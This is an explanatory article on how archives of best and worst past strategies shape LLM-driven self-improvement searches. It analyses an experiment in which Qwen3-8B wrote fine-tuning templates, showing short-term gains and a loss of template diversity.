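# Archives of Best and Worst Past Strategies in AI Self-Improvement: Short-Term Gains and Loss of Diversity

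## What is an archive of past strategies, and how does a language model search with one?

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself to do better at a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by whether they change the weights of the underlying model (the numbers that training adjusts) or the scaffold around it (its prompts, memory, tools and control code). The idea is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite and test its own problem-solving rules, though it relied on a human user to read the results and remove the bad rules. Today a large language model usually writes the changes and an evaluation program scores them. Google DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs this way, on more than fifty unsolved problems in mathematics, and it beat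 the previous record on about one in five.

An archive is a record of past strategies and their scores. A "strategy" can be whatever the system is looking for, such as a program, a prompt or a recipe for making training data. Designers must decide how much of the archive to show the proposer, the language model that suggests new strategies. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed a proposer its two best and two worst strategies. They found some short-term robustness but also a faster loss of diversity.

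### The search loop

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, write the loop as a few lines of pseudocode. Slightly simplified, it runs:

```
archive ← starting strategies and their scores
repeat until the budget runs out:
    context  ← select(archive)
    strategy ← proposer(task, context)
    score    ← evaluate(strategy)
    archive  ← archive + (strategy, score)
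return the best strategy in the archive
```

The function `select` takes the archive and returns the retained context, which is the part that goes into the proposer's prompt. This can be the whole archive, a subset, or nothing. In top-*k* retention, `select` returns only the *k* highest-scoring strategies.

El and colleagues tested how much this one line matters. Their proposer designed small programs that call a language model to answer questions in mathematics, reading comprehension and science. Every run stored every design, but the prompt held either all designs so far, only the seven that the search had started with, or the seven best scorers. The proposer did better when it saw only the starting seven than when it saw everything. Averaged over four question sets, the best design scored 55.0 on the training questions when the prompt held everything, 60.0 with the starting seven, and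 60.3 with the top seven. On held-out questions the figures were 52.2, 55.9 and 55.2. With three runs per setting, the gap between the starting seven and the top seven means little.

A proposer is frozen if its weights stay fixed during the search, and trained if the system updates them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a fixed model, has a frozen proposer. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, two systems for mathematical and scientific problems, train theirs. Past results can affect a frozen proposer's next suggestion only through the prompt. Training adds a line to the pseudocode, `proposer ← update(proposer, archive)`, so a strategy can keep influencing proposals through the weights long after it has left the prompt. One common update, winner imitation, fine-tunes the proposer on its own highest-scoring outputs. If a trained proposer starts to repeat itself, the cause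 may therefore be the training as well as the archive.

### Three uses of an archive

Researchers use the word "archive" for at least three different things, and papers do not always make clear which they mean.

An archive can be a complete record of past strategies. Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, search for programs that manage an AI assistant's memory of past conversations. They keep every program that reaches full evaluation, along with its scores, its execution traces and a diagnosis of what went wrong. Weak programs stay in the archive so that later proposals can return to them. Storing all this takes very few resources, but Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDiscover* that every entry the proposing model reads takes up room in its context.

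The archive can also be a pool from which the system draws one strategy, the parent, for the proposer to modify. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact rule for this draw. The parent is chosen at random from the *K* best programs so far with probability 1 − ε, and from the whole history with probability ε. Setting *K* = 1 and ε = 0 gives a purely greedy search that always modifies the current best program. In a circle-packing test in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), however, a weighted draw of parents outperformed always taking the top program.

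An archive can also be a set of examples that appear together in the prompt. OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, adds several past programs to the prompt as "inspirations" without changing how it chooses the parent. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also separates the parent from the inspirations. It defines a search strategy as something that takes the database and returns a parent, an instruction for how to vary it, and optionally a set of inspirations.

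A single system can do all of this. The optimizer in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has a full search history that the proposer can query, a smaller archive that supplies parents, and a short ledger of recent strategies and outcomes that is inserted into the prompt. *FormalEvolve* (2026), which is about translating mathematics into machine-checkable statements, instead uses one store for both parents and prompt examples, but its rule for admitting candidates (they must compile) is still separate from its rule for sampling them.

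Evidence about one of these uses may not apply to another. Gupta and colleagues enlarged the pool of top programs across twelve pairings of model and problem, and a larger pool did not significantly beat the greedy baseline on any of them. The proposer received one parent at a time, whatever the size of the pool, so the test did not measure whether showing it the top *k* strategies together is useful. The word "parent" can cause confusion here because El and colleagues also use it for their seven best designs, which all appear in the prompt together.

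Experimenters can remove these channels one at a time. *PINNForge* (2026) studies the automated design of neural networks for physics equations. In one of its ablations, the proposer sees a summary of past experience but no past designs or parents. In another, it sees the parents but not how they performed. A comparison between "with archive" and "without archive" may combine several such changes.

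### What it means for proposals to grow alike

Exploitation means refining what already scores well, and exploration means trying something unlike it. Researchers implement the two in ways that can conflict. Gupta and colleagues distinguish them by where the parent program comes from, with exploitation drawing on the elite and exploration on the whole history. Liu and colleagues distinguish them by what the prompt asks for, counting local refinement as exploitation and structural redesign as exploration. A search that picks a mediocre old program and changes one constant in it is therefore exploring by Gupta's definition and exploiting by Liu's. Which kind of step helps more depends on the problem. Liu and colleagues note that small adjustments to a few placements can improve a near-feasible packing, whereas a rule that assigns each AI model to the least busy processor soon stops improving,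 and further progress requires a different formulation of the problem.

Homogenization occurs when successive or simultaneous proposals become more similar. Novelty pressure is any rule that rewards or keeps strategies for differing from others, not only for scoring well. A simple example is the filter in *ShinkaEvolve*, which rejects near-duplicates before evaluation. MAP-Elites is more elaborate and keeps the best strategy of each kind.

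Strategies can be similar within a batch, when proposals from the same round resemble each other, or across rounds, when one round's proposals resemble those of the next. Neither kind of similarity implies the other. For example, a proposer could offer the same five very different strategies every round, so each batch would be diverse but the search would find nothing new. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) measured similarity across rounds. In chains of 300 successive edits by a language model, the median chain passed through only about ten distinct program skeletons, and most changes substituted small parts within a recurring structure.

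Programs with similar code can behave differently. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) compare two route-planning programs that differ in a single function. One always travels to the nearest unvisited point and the other to the farthest, yet measures of code structure rate the two as identical. Conversely, a recursive and an iterative version of the same search procedure look quite different but do the same thing. Zhang and Lu propose comparing the intermediate solutions that programs pass through as they run. This method is better but still imperfect. On their test pairs, it gave a similarity score of 1.00 where behaviour matched and wording did not, but it also gave an average of 0.73 to similarly worded pairs that differed in both behaviour and results.

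Behavioural measures can also mislead. El and colleagues count two designs as similar when they answer the same questions correctly, so any group of strong designs will look alike. They acknowledge this bias and found similar trends with a different distance measure.

A high similarity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended prompts. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8, the similarity score that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Some of the effect remained, since same-prompt pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Proposals in an archive search all answer nearly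 the same prompt, often in a fixed format, so they will score as fairly similar from the start. A rise in similarity during the search is therefore better evidence of convergence than a high score alone.

### One round under four selection rules

In an invented example, a system is searching for a way to plan delivery routes, and its archive holds five strategies with scores out of 100. The table shows which strategies each of four versions of `select` puts in the prompt.

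| Strategy | Score | Show none | Show all | Top two | Top two and bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: go to the nearest address next, then reorder stops three at a time | 78 | – | shown | shown | shown |
| B: go to the nearest address next, then reorder stops two at a time | 74 | – | shown | shown | shown |
| C: split the town into districts and plan each one separately | 61 | – | shown | – | – |
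| D: go to the nearest address next, with no reordering | 55 | – | shown | – | shown |
| E: go to the farthest address next | 20 | – | shown | – | shown |

If the prompt shows no past strategies, the proposer has only the task description. It may well suggest D, the obvious first idea, and the system will use another evaluation on D. Nothing in the prompt steers it towards A and B either. A frozen proposer therefore starts the fiftieth round with the same information it had in the first.

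A prompt that shows all five entries includes everything in the archive, but not what the archive never stored, such as why C got only 61. Perhaps the idea was fine and the districts were badly drawn. Three of the five entries are versions of nearest-address-next, so the prompt is weighted toward that approach even before any selection. Five entries fit easily into a prompt, but five thousand may not.

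Under the top-two rule, the proposer receives A and B, which are nearly identical. It gets no warning about E and doesn't see C, the only other approach that works at all. It might naturally suggest reordering stops four at a time. Suppose this new strategy, F, scores 79. F enters the archive and replaces B in the prompt, so the next round starts from F and A, which are also nearly identical.

Adding the bottom two supplies the warning about E but still leaves out C, whose score falls in the middle. In an archive of a hundred strategies, this rule would leave out ninety-six. The failure label on D could also mislead, because A and B are D with a repair step added. A proposer that takes the labels at face value might avoid the approach that A and B share. When F enters the archive with a score of 79, B drops out of the top two and is no longer shown, while D and E remain until a new strategy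 scores below 55.

These rules affect only the prompt. C stays in the record under every rule, so a system that also draws parents from its full history could still give C to the proposer at any time.

A and B may narrow the model's next proposals as well as inform them. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this effect as fixation: a language model generates each word from the words before it, so if an early idea in a list of fitness products is a device that tracks progress, later ideas may also involve tracking progress. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report something similar in long searches by coding agents, which become anchored to their own earlier reasoning. Their remedy is to start a fresh agent with an empty context and let it query the same database of past attempts. After more than five candidates without progress, such a restart raised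 both the chance of an improvement and its size. The agents themselves chose many of the restart moments, so this is not a randomized comparison, but it fits the view that the material in a proposer's context anchors it, not the existence of a record.

Including a few past strategies in a prompt can therefore keep a search from trying E twice, but it can also keep the search from ever returning to C. It is an open question which effect is larger when the prompt shows only a small archive of the best and worst attempts.

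## What happened when a model was shown its two best and two worst strategies?

Cheong and colleagues built their experiment on SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a language model writes its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested SEAL by having the model read a short passage from SQuAD, a public collection of passages with questions and answers, and list the passage's implications. They then trained a copy of the model on the passage and the list. The copy had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it, so it could use only what the training had left in its weights.

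The copy's accuracy is the list's score. In each round the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the best list for each passage. After two rounds, accuracy rose from 39.7 to 47.0 per cent. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent, hardly more than the 32.7 per cent the model scored without training.

All of those lists came from the same human-written instruction, which asked for implications. Zweiger and colleagues also tried other instructions, and the choice of instruction mattered more than the two rounds of training. When they asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, it reached 49.4 per cent before any rounds of training. But a person had to think of that instruction, and Cheong and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could find good ones by itself.

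### How the new experiment worked

In their version, the proposer writes a template that combines an instruction for turning any passage into training text with six settings for the fine-tuning that follows. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, keeps a layer's original weights *W* fixed and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, so that for an input *x* the layer computes *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx* instead of *Wx*. The six settings are *r*, which determines the size of the small matrices; α, which scales their effect; the dropout (the share of the small matrices' input that is randomly zeroed during training); the learning rate (the size of each training step); the number of epochs (passes over the text); and the batch size (the number of pieces of text used in each step).

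The proposer was Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that reasons before it answers. Earlier Qwen models often failed to write usable templates. A round went like this:

1. The proposer writes five templates without having seen any passage. Three come from cautious sampling and two from more random sampling.
2. It applies each template three times to each of 50 training passages, which makes 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 self-edits.
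3. For each self-edit, a fresh copy of the proposer trains on the resulting text and then answers the passage's questions from memory. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grades the answers.
4. For each passage, the researchers take the two best templates among those that raised accuracy, together with the best text that each one produced. They fine-tune the proposer on all of these, and the next round begins.

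To validate each round, the proposer wrote one more template and applied it once to each of 200 passages not used in training.

The researchers discard the trained copies after scoring them, so the experiment measures how well a single update works. Making updates build on one another is harder. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row without resetting the model. By the end, its accuracy on the earlier passages had fallen to 1.3 per cent.

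Cheong and colleagues also left the original passage out of the training text, although SEAL had included it. They wanted any gain to come from the text that the template produced, not from training on the passage itself.

### What the archive added to the prompt

Cheong and colleagues ran this search with an archive and without one. In the run without an archive, the proposer saw only a description of the task. Earlier rounds could influence it only through its retrained weights. In the archive run, a file stored every template that the researchers had scored, and the prompt displayed the two with the highest accuracy and the two with the lowest. Beside each stood its accuracy and its normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the template achieved:

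normalized gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A template that lifts accuracy from 30 to 44 per cent, for example, has a normalized gain of 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.2.

In the prompt, Cheong and colleagues also asked the proposer to work out what had made the winners succeed and to develop that or combine it with something new. They asked it to work out why the losers had failed and generally avoid their approach, unless it could repair the specific flaw. They also asked it to innovate, with the goal of beating the best template so far. Their advice on the fine-tuning settings was more conservative. The proposer could be creative with the instruction but should "follow largely similar hyperparameters as the best templates".

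So that the first prompt could display four templates, Cheong and colleagues started the archive with human-designed ones from the SEAL paper, or the nearest equivalents they could make.

| Place in the archive | Instruction | Recorded accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4 |
| Second best | Produce a long list of implications | 49.3 |
| Second worst | Repeat the passage verbatim | 33.5 |
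| Worst | (left blank) | 13.8 |

The fine-tuning settings, including a learning rate of 0.001 and ten epochs, also came from SEAL. Cheong and colleagues copied the accuracies from SEAL's published result files.

For comparison, they ran SEAL's own method with two fixed templates, "Rewrite" and "Implications". In these runs the model could learn to fill in the template better but could not change it. It produced 15 texts per passage, so each round again had 750 self-edits.

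### Accuracy over five rounds

The table gives accuracy on the 200 validation passages, in per cent. The proposer in round 0 is the original Qwen3-8B, before any retraining.

| Round | With archive | No archive | Fixed "Rewrite" | Fixed "Implications" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 27.9 | 46.9 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 45.1 | 27.9 | 45.6 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 28.1 | 43.6 | 27.9 |
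| 4 | 36.5 | 28.7 | 40.7 | 27.4 |

With the archive, accuracy fell sharply, recovered to a peak in round 2 and then declined, while without it accuracy barely changed. From round 1 onwards, the run with the archive scored 8 to 17 points higher than the run without it. It also comfortably beat "Implications" but never passed "Rewrite". It drew level with "Rewrite" in round 2, mostly because "Rewrite" had by then lost nearly five points.

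The highest figure in the table is for "Rewrite" in round 0, so using a good human template without training would have beaten everything else Cheong and colleagues tried.

The accuracy tables have no entry for Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much the model learned from the weaker runs. Related models give a rough baseline. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 28.2 per cent of questions on 100 SQuAD passages correctly without seeing the passages, and Zweiger and colleagues' model answered 32.7 per cent. The search without an archive scored 26 to 29 per cent, which is close to what a model might score from what it already knew. "Implications" started below that level, so SEAL's settings may have made Qwen3-8B somewhat worse.

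The decline of "Rewrite" is odd, since the same template improved with training in SEAL, from 49.4 to 55.6 per cent. Cheong and colleagues list several changes that might explain the difference. The training text left out the passage, the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, the settings suited a different model, and the proposer trained on two winners per passage instead of SEAL's one.

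They also noticed that the rewrites got shorter, from about 2,480 characters in round 0 to 1,830 in round 4, while the lists of implications grew from 2,260 to 3,200. They hypothesise that a long rewrite has more chances to distort a fact. Selection would then favour short, safe rewrites, which leave more out. The archive run, whose templates also relied on paraphrase, may have declined for the same reason. Its text shrank after the peak, but it had already shrunk from 1,930 to 1,545 characters between rounds 1 and 2, while accuracy was still rising, so length can be only part of the explanation.

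### The collapse in round 0 and the recovery

Round 0 is the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because no retraining had happened yet and the two searches differed only in their prompts. The search with the archive was less accurate. It scored 4.4 per cent on the validation passages, against 26.3 per cent for the other search, and 18.5 per cent against 35.9 on the training passages.

Cheong and colleagues blame the learning rate. Two of the five training templates in the archive run set it to 0.005, five times SEAL's value, and the validation template set it to 0.0015. Lee, Ko and colleagues explain in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) that each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces error, by a distance proportional to the learning rate. If the rate is too high, the step overshoots, and training can become unstable or diverge.

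This explanation is convincing for the templates at a learning rate of 0.005. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tried a range of learning rates on nine models, including Qwen3-8B, and found that LoRA worked best at about 0.001 regardless of model size. In 38 of their roughly 1,000 runs, the model was no better than before training, and all 38 used the highest rate they tried, 0.003. Their tasks and batch sizes were different, but 0.005 is well above the rate at which those runs failed.

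The templates support the same conclusion. One of the two used with a learning rate of 0.005 had instructions to write paraphrases in several formats (bullet points, questions and answers, a table), followed by a list of implications. The template behind the 45.1 per cent peak had almost identical instructions, but was used with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten epochs instead of fifteen.

The 4.4 per cent on the validation passages is harder to explain. The learning rate of 0.0015 was only 1.5 times the rate at which "Rewrite" reached 50.3. The template that scored 4.4 per cent also ran for fifteen epochs, and its instruction asked for "hypothetical scenarios or alternative explanations", so the copies trained on claims that were not in the passages. Any of these could have lowered the score, and no run varied them separately.

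The two extreme templates don't account for the whole gap on the training passages either. Both immediately entered the archive's bottom two and pushed out an entry with a recorded accuracy of 13.8 per cent, so both must have scored lower than that. Since all five templates averaged 18.5 per cent, the other three must have averaged between about 22 and 31 per cent, which is still below the 35.9 per cent of the search without an archive.

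The archive may even have led the model to choose high learning rates. In the search without the archive, no template in round 0 had a rate above 0.0005. All the human templates in the archive used 0.001, and the task description, which was the same in both searches, described rates up to 0.005 as typical. The worst templates in the archive had the same learning rate as the best, so the prompt did not yet contain any warning against higher rates.

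That changed in round 1. The two failures had replaced the old bottom two, so the proposer now saw templates with a rate of 0.005 labelled as the worst on record. Cheong and colleagues attribute the recovery to this, which is why they claim that an archive makes a search somewhat more robust in the short term.

Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers had also fine-tuned the proposer on the winners of round 0, so both the proposer and the prompt changed between the rounds. Only templates that raised accuracy could win, so this training alone would have steered the proposer away from extreme learning rates. Chance may also have contributed, because each validation score depends on a single template, and the draw after a very bad one will usually be better. Rerunning the search with the original four archive entries held fixed, or with an updating archive but without further training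 the proposer, could help separate these explanations.

Crediting the archive with robustness is also awkward here, because the search without an archive never collapsed and so had nothing to recover from.

### Knowledge as well as memory

The archive was meant to test whether a record of past attempts helps, but only the archive run began with the best human template in its prompt. That run approached the accuracy of "Rewrite", a strategy the proposer could read from the start. Its most accurate template, paraphrases followed by implications, is close to a combination of the two winning strategies that Cheong and colleagues had put in the prompt.

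Without the archive, the proposer had to find such a strategy alone, and the task description made this difficult. Cheong and colleagues advised the proposer to avoid relying only on standard techniques such as summarization, and to "prefer high risk, high reward instructions". It soon suggested taking notes as metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. These may be creative, but the answers to SQuAD questions are plain facts. The prompt in the archive run included the same advice, but also two plain instructions labelled as the most accurate so far.

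The archive also supplied fine-tuning settings, and by the last round the two searches were training their copies very differently.

| Setting in the round 4 validation template | With archive | No archive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Epochs | 10 | 5 |
| Pieces of text per training step | 1 | 8 |

If a template turns a passage into 24 pieces of text, the copy takes 24 × 10 = 240 training steps with the archive run's settings. With the other run's settings, it takes 24 × 5 / 8 = 15 steps, and the learning rate is less than a third as high. The search without an archive may therefore have had low accuracy partly because its copies barely trained.

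The archive run did not have to discover SEAL's settings. Zweiger and colleagues had already found them by trying combinations of learning rate, epochs, batch size and LoRA size, and only the archive run was given them. This matters even though choosing good settings is arguably part of the search, since they belong to the template.

This kind of comparison can be misleading. Lee and colleagues retested nine variants of LoRA, many of which had seemed to improve substantially on the original under fixed or narrowly tuned settings. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, all of them, including the original, reached peak results within 1 to 2 per cent of each other. Some of the archive's lead might also disappear if the metaphor templates ran with SEAL's settings.

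The copied accuracies are also a problem because they came from a different model and a different grader, and from training text that included the passage. This made little difference for "Rewrite", which Cheong and colleagues measured at 49.6 per cent on their own training passages, compared with the recorded 49.4. But "Implications" fell from 39.7 per cent in SEAL to 20.0 in their set-up. The long list of implications, second in the archive with 49.3, is similar to that template and may have been much weaker than its recorded accuracy. A new template still had to beat 49.3 to enter the top two. None did, so the model was shown the same two best templates throughout.

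A fairer test of memory would put the four human templates in both prompts and let only one search add to the archive. Alternatively, the archive could start empty and fill with the proposer's own attempts.

### One template and one run

The validation accuracies have 95 per cent confidence intervals of about three points either way. Cheong and colleagues calculate the half-width of each interval as 1.96σ/√*N*, where *N* is the number of passages and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across them. The intervals therefore describe how much the result might change with other passages, but not how much it might change if the proposer wrote a different template or someone ran the whole search again. A lead of 8 to 17 points may be less secure than the intervals suggest.

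The template matters a great deal, and validation used only one per round. The archive's lead looks much smaller on the training passages, where each accuracy averages over five templates with three texts each.

| Round | Archive's lead on validation passages (points) | Archive's lead on training passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21.9 | −17.4 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
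| 4 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

From round 1 onwards, every lead on the training passages is smaller than the uncertainty in the no-archive accuracy alone, about six points either way.

Most of the difference between the two columns comes from the search without an archive, which scored 6 to 10 points higher on the training passages than on the validation passages. This gap was already there in round 0, before any retraining, so it probably didn't arise because the proposer had memorized the training passages. The validation templates may have been unlucky draws, though bad luck in five straight rounds would be surprising. Or Qwen3-8B may have already known more about the training passages, and light fine-tuning left that knowledge intact. The training passages were not simply easier for every method, since the two fixed templates scored almost the same on both sets in round 0. Whatever the cause, the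 size of the archive's advantage depends heavily on which column is used.

The peak of 45.1 per cent is also probably partly luck, because it is the highest of five noisy results. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes this problem in an evolutionary search over small code-writing systems. When the researchers scored their main systems again and averaged five runs, the scores dropped by 5 to 7 per cent.

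Cheong and colleagues report one run of each search. Repeating them would have taken a lot of computing time, since a round of 750 evaluations took Zweiger and colleagues about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. But single runs can be a poor guide to which search method is better. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three methods forty times each on five problems. On one problem, planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers, the EvoX method ranked last on the expected result of a single run but first on the best result out of forty. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on how many times each search is run.

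The experiment also had no run that showed the model only the two best templates, so it cannot establish whether including the two worst helped. Both searches used winner imitation, which can also make templates more similar.

No run combined an archive with novelty pressure. The closest features were the prompts' calls for creativity and the more random sampling of two templates per round. Cheong and colleagues suggest that an archive may need novelty pressure to keep improving on good human strategies, but they infer this from how their own archive fell short and did not test it.

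## How did that archive narrow the search?

Cheong and colleagues inferred the need for novelty pressure mainly from how similar the templates became. In both searches, the five templates in a round grew more alike over time, and they ended up more alike in the search with the archive. The researchers measured similarity separately for the instructions and the fine-tuning settings.

### Measuring likeness

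To compare two instructions, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Five templates form ten pairs, and the text similarity of a round is the average over those pairs:

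text similarity = mean of (1 + cosine) / 2

This formula rescales the cosine to a range from 0 to 1, which makes the scores look high. A score of 0.8 is a cosine of only 0.6, and a score of 0.5 is a cosine of zero. Even unrelated texts usually score above 0.5, because trained embedding models produce vectors that lie in a narrow cone. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that this gives unrelated texts a large positive cosine, whose size depends on the model. Cheong and colleagues don't report how unrelated texts score with their model, so the rise in the scores matters more than their level.

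The settings similarity compares two templates one setting at a time. It uses the ratio between the two values for the learning rate, *r* and α, and the difference for the dropout, epochs and batch size. The researchers divide each gap by the width of a fixed range (for the learning rate, 0.00001 to 0.005) and subtract the result from 1. They average these scores over the six settings and the ten pairs of templates. A score of 1 means that all five templates have the same settings.

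This measure also produces high scores easily. Two templates in the archive run's first batch had settings that differed only in learning rate, 0.0005 versus 0.005. Their settings similarity is 0.94, even though the researchers blame the higher rate for the collapse in round 0.

### What the templates became

The table gives both scores at the start and end of the two searches, with the average cosine in brackets.

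| Round | Text, no archive | Text, with archive | Settings, no archive | Settings, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 (0.59) | 0.806 (0.61) | 0.835 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 0.923 (0.85) | 0.973 (0.95) | 0.918 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.929 (0.86) | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.975 | 1.00 |

The two searches differ more in their cosines than in their final text scores, which were 0.93 and 0.98. The average cosine began at about 0.6 in both searches. By round 4, it had reached 0.86 without an archive and 0.96 with one, so its distance from 1 had shrunk to about a third of its original size without the archive and a tenth with it.

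The search without an archive also stopped narrowing earlier. Cheong and colleagues write that both of its scores kept rising, but its text similarity reached 0.928 in round 2 and then barely changed.

The instructions changed as follows:

| Search | Round 0 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No archive | Synonym swaps, paradoxes, decision trees, labels for who did what to whom | Metaphors, if–then statements and paradoxes |
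| With archive | Analogies, taking the passage apart and rebuilding it, paraphrases followed by implications | Paraphrases followed by implications |

In the archive run's last batch, two templates were identical in wording and settings. Both specified paraphrases in several formats, such as bullet points or a table, followed by a list of implications. A third differed only in that it used "paraphrase" instead of "paraphrased version", and a fourth specified different perspectives instead of different formats. Each template accounts for 150 of a round's 750 self-edits, so the exact duplicate used a fifth of the round on a strategy already being tested.

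Like the template behind the round 2 peak, these blend the archive's two original winners. The second half repeats one winner's wording, "list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". Blending is a natural result of putting both winners in one prompt, and the prompt's advice to build on them also encouraged it. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) uses the same effect deliberately. It puts a few parent texts in a prompt and treats the model's continuation as their offspring, much as biological crossover mixes the genes of two parents.

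Two of the five templates in round 0 already combined paraphrases with implications, as the final version did, and one of them listed the same formats. The later rounds mostly dropped the alternatives.

Some of the gap between the two searches may come from wording. The final templates without an archive are long and ask for much the same devices in different orders and quantities. A reader might well call them one strategy, but every rearrangement lowers their cosine similarity. The archive run's templates are short and have less to rearrange. But a small change in a short instruction can matter a lot, since a table and a paraphrase from a new perspective are quite different training texts. Comparing the texts that the templates produced would have been a useful check.

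### Before any training

In round 0, when only the prompts differed, showing the archive hardly affected how alike the instructions were. Their text similarity was 0.806 with the archive and 0.795 without it. The settings were more alike with the archive, with a similarity of 0.933 compared to 0.835 without it.

Cheong and colleagues do not make this comparison, which uses one batch of five templates from each search. Each template appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual template can change the average substantially. If its cosine with each of the other four were 0.2 lower, the text similarity would drop by 0.04, more than three times the difference between the two searches.

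The difference in settings is larger and clearly comes from the archive prompt, which advised the proposer to stay close to the best templates' settings. Without this advice, α ranged from 16 to 128 in the first batch, whereas most templates proposed with it had α = 128 and *r* = 64. Both are double the archive's values, so the ratio α/*r* was unchanged.

The archive run's settings similarity score rose by only 0.07, half as much as the other run's, because it started so high. The researchers regard the high score as largely expected, given their advice, and put more weight on the text. Agreement on settings may even have been useful after two templates had failed with extreme learning rates.

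The archive did influence the first instructions, though the text similarity cannot detect it. Two of them open with "Let's read", as SEAL's templates do, and two include a list of implications. No template in the other search's first batch does either. The archive seems to have made the proposals more like its own entries without immediately making them more like one another. Measuring the distance between each new template and the four in the prompt would have shown this directly.

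The extra narrowing of the text came after the researchers began retraining the proposer on its winners. This timing fits their explanation that the archive gave the retrained model a fixed set of examples to return to, but it does not show how much the archive would have narrowed a frozen proposer's text over several rounds.

### Why the prompt stopped changing

The archive was supposed to grow with the search, and the file that stored it did. The prompt changed only once.

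After round 0, the two templates with a learning rate of 0.005 took both of the bottom places.

| Shown as | Round 0 | Rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | "Rewrite"; a long list of implications | The same |
| Two worst | Repeat the passage; a blank instruction | Linked analogies retold as a story; paraphrases followed by implications |

From then on, a new template could enter the prompt only if it scored above 49.3 per cent, the second winner's recorded accuracy, or below the two failures. The batches in rounds 1 to 4 averaged between 36 and 40 per cent on the training passages, and no template scored high or low enough to enter. Neither a template that scored 20 per cent nor one that scored 48 would have affected the next prompt.

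By the time the proposer wrote its last batch, the archive held 24 templates, 20 of them the proposer's own. The prompt included only two of those 20, the two with the lowest scores. Cheong and colleagues conclude that the archive had stopped working as a memory and become a fixed influence on the search.

One of the failures may have narrowed the search further. It was an early version of the blend with too high a learning rate, and the prompt allowed the proposer to reuse a losing strategy if it could fix the specific flaw. The obvious fix was to keep the instruction and lower the learning rate, which gives almost exactly the template that came to dominate.

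The proposer then received the same prompt in every later round, and the same fix was obvious each time. It had already tried that fix, with mediocre results, but the prompt never included mediocre results. This could explain some of the repetition, although the retraining alone may have been enough to cause it.

### Scores from another experiment

The 49.3 per cent threshold came from SEAL, which used a different model, grader and training text from the new experiment. SEAL's figures also came from 200 evaluation passages, while Cheong and colleagues scored new templates on the 50 training passages.

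Zweiger and colleagues had warned against reusing old results. In SEAL, the reward for a self-edit depends on the weights of the model that trains on it, so a reward collected with an earlier version of the model may become "stale and misaligned" for the current one. They therefore scored every new self-edit with the current model. An archive that keeps scores for many rounds without checking them risks relying on stale ones.

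The imported score for "Rewrite" was about right at the start, but over the five rounds of its own run, "Rewrite" fell to 43.3 per cent accuracy on the training passages. A score that was accurate in round 0 can be too high after the model has been retrained.

The score of the long list of implications is more doubtful, because the shorter "Implications" template lost about 20 points, roughly half its accuracy, under the new conditions. Nobody retested the long version, but it would have scored about 30 per cent if it had lost as many points, or about 25 per cent if it had lost the same proportion.

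Either figure would have changed the search. The five templates in round 1 averaged 38.0 per cent on the training passages, so at least one scored 38.0 or more. That template would have taken second place and changed the prompt again. The freeze may therefore have resulted as much from an imported number as from the rule of showing the top two and bottom two. Testing the long list properly would have taken 150 self-edits, a fifth of one round.

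Archives can hold misleading scores even when all the measurements come from the same experiment. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) discusses searches that collect good strategies that differ from one another. If such a search evaluates each strategy only once and the scores are noisy, its archive tends to fill with strategies that scored well by luck. In Cheong and colleagues' archive, the scores were misleading more because conditions had changed than because of luck, but measuring the entries again would help with both problems.

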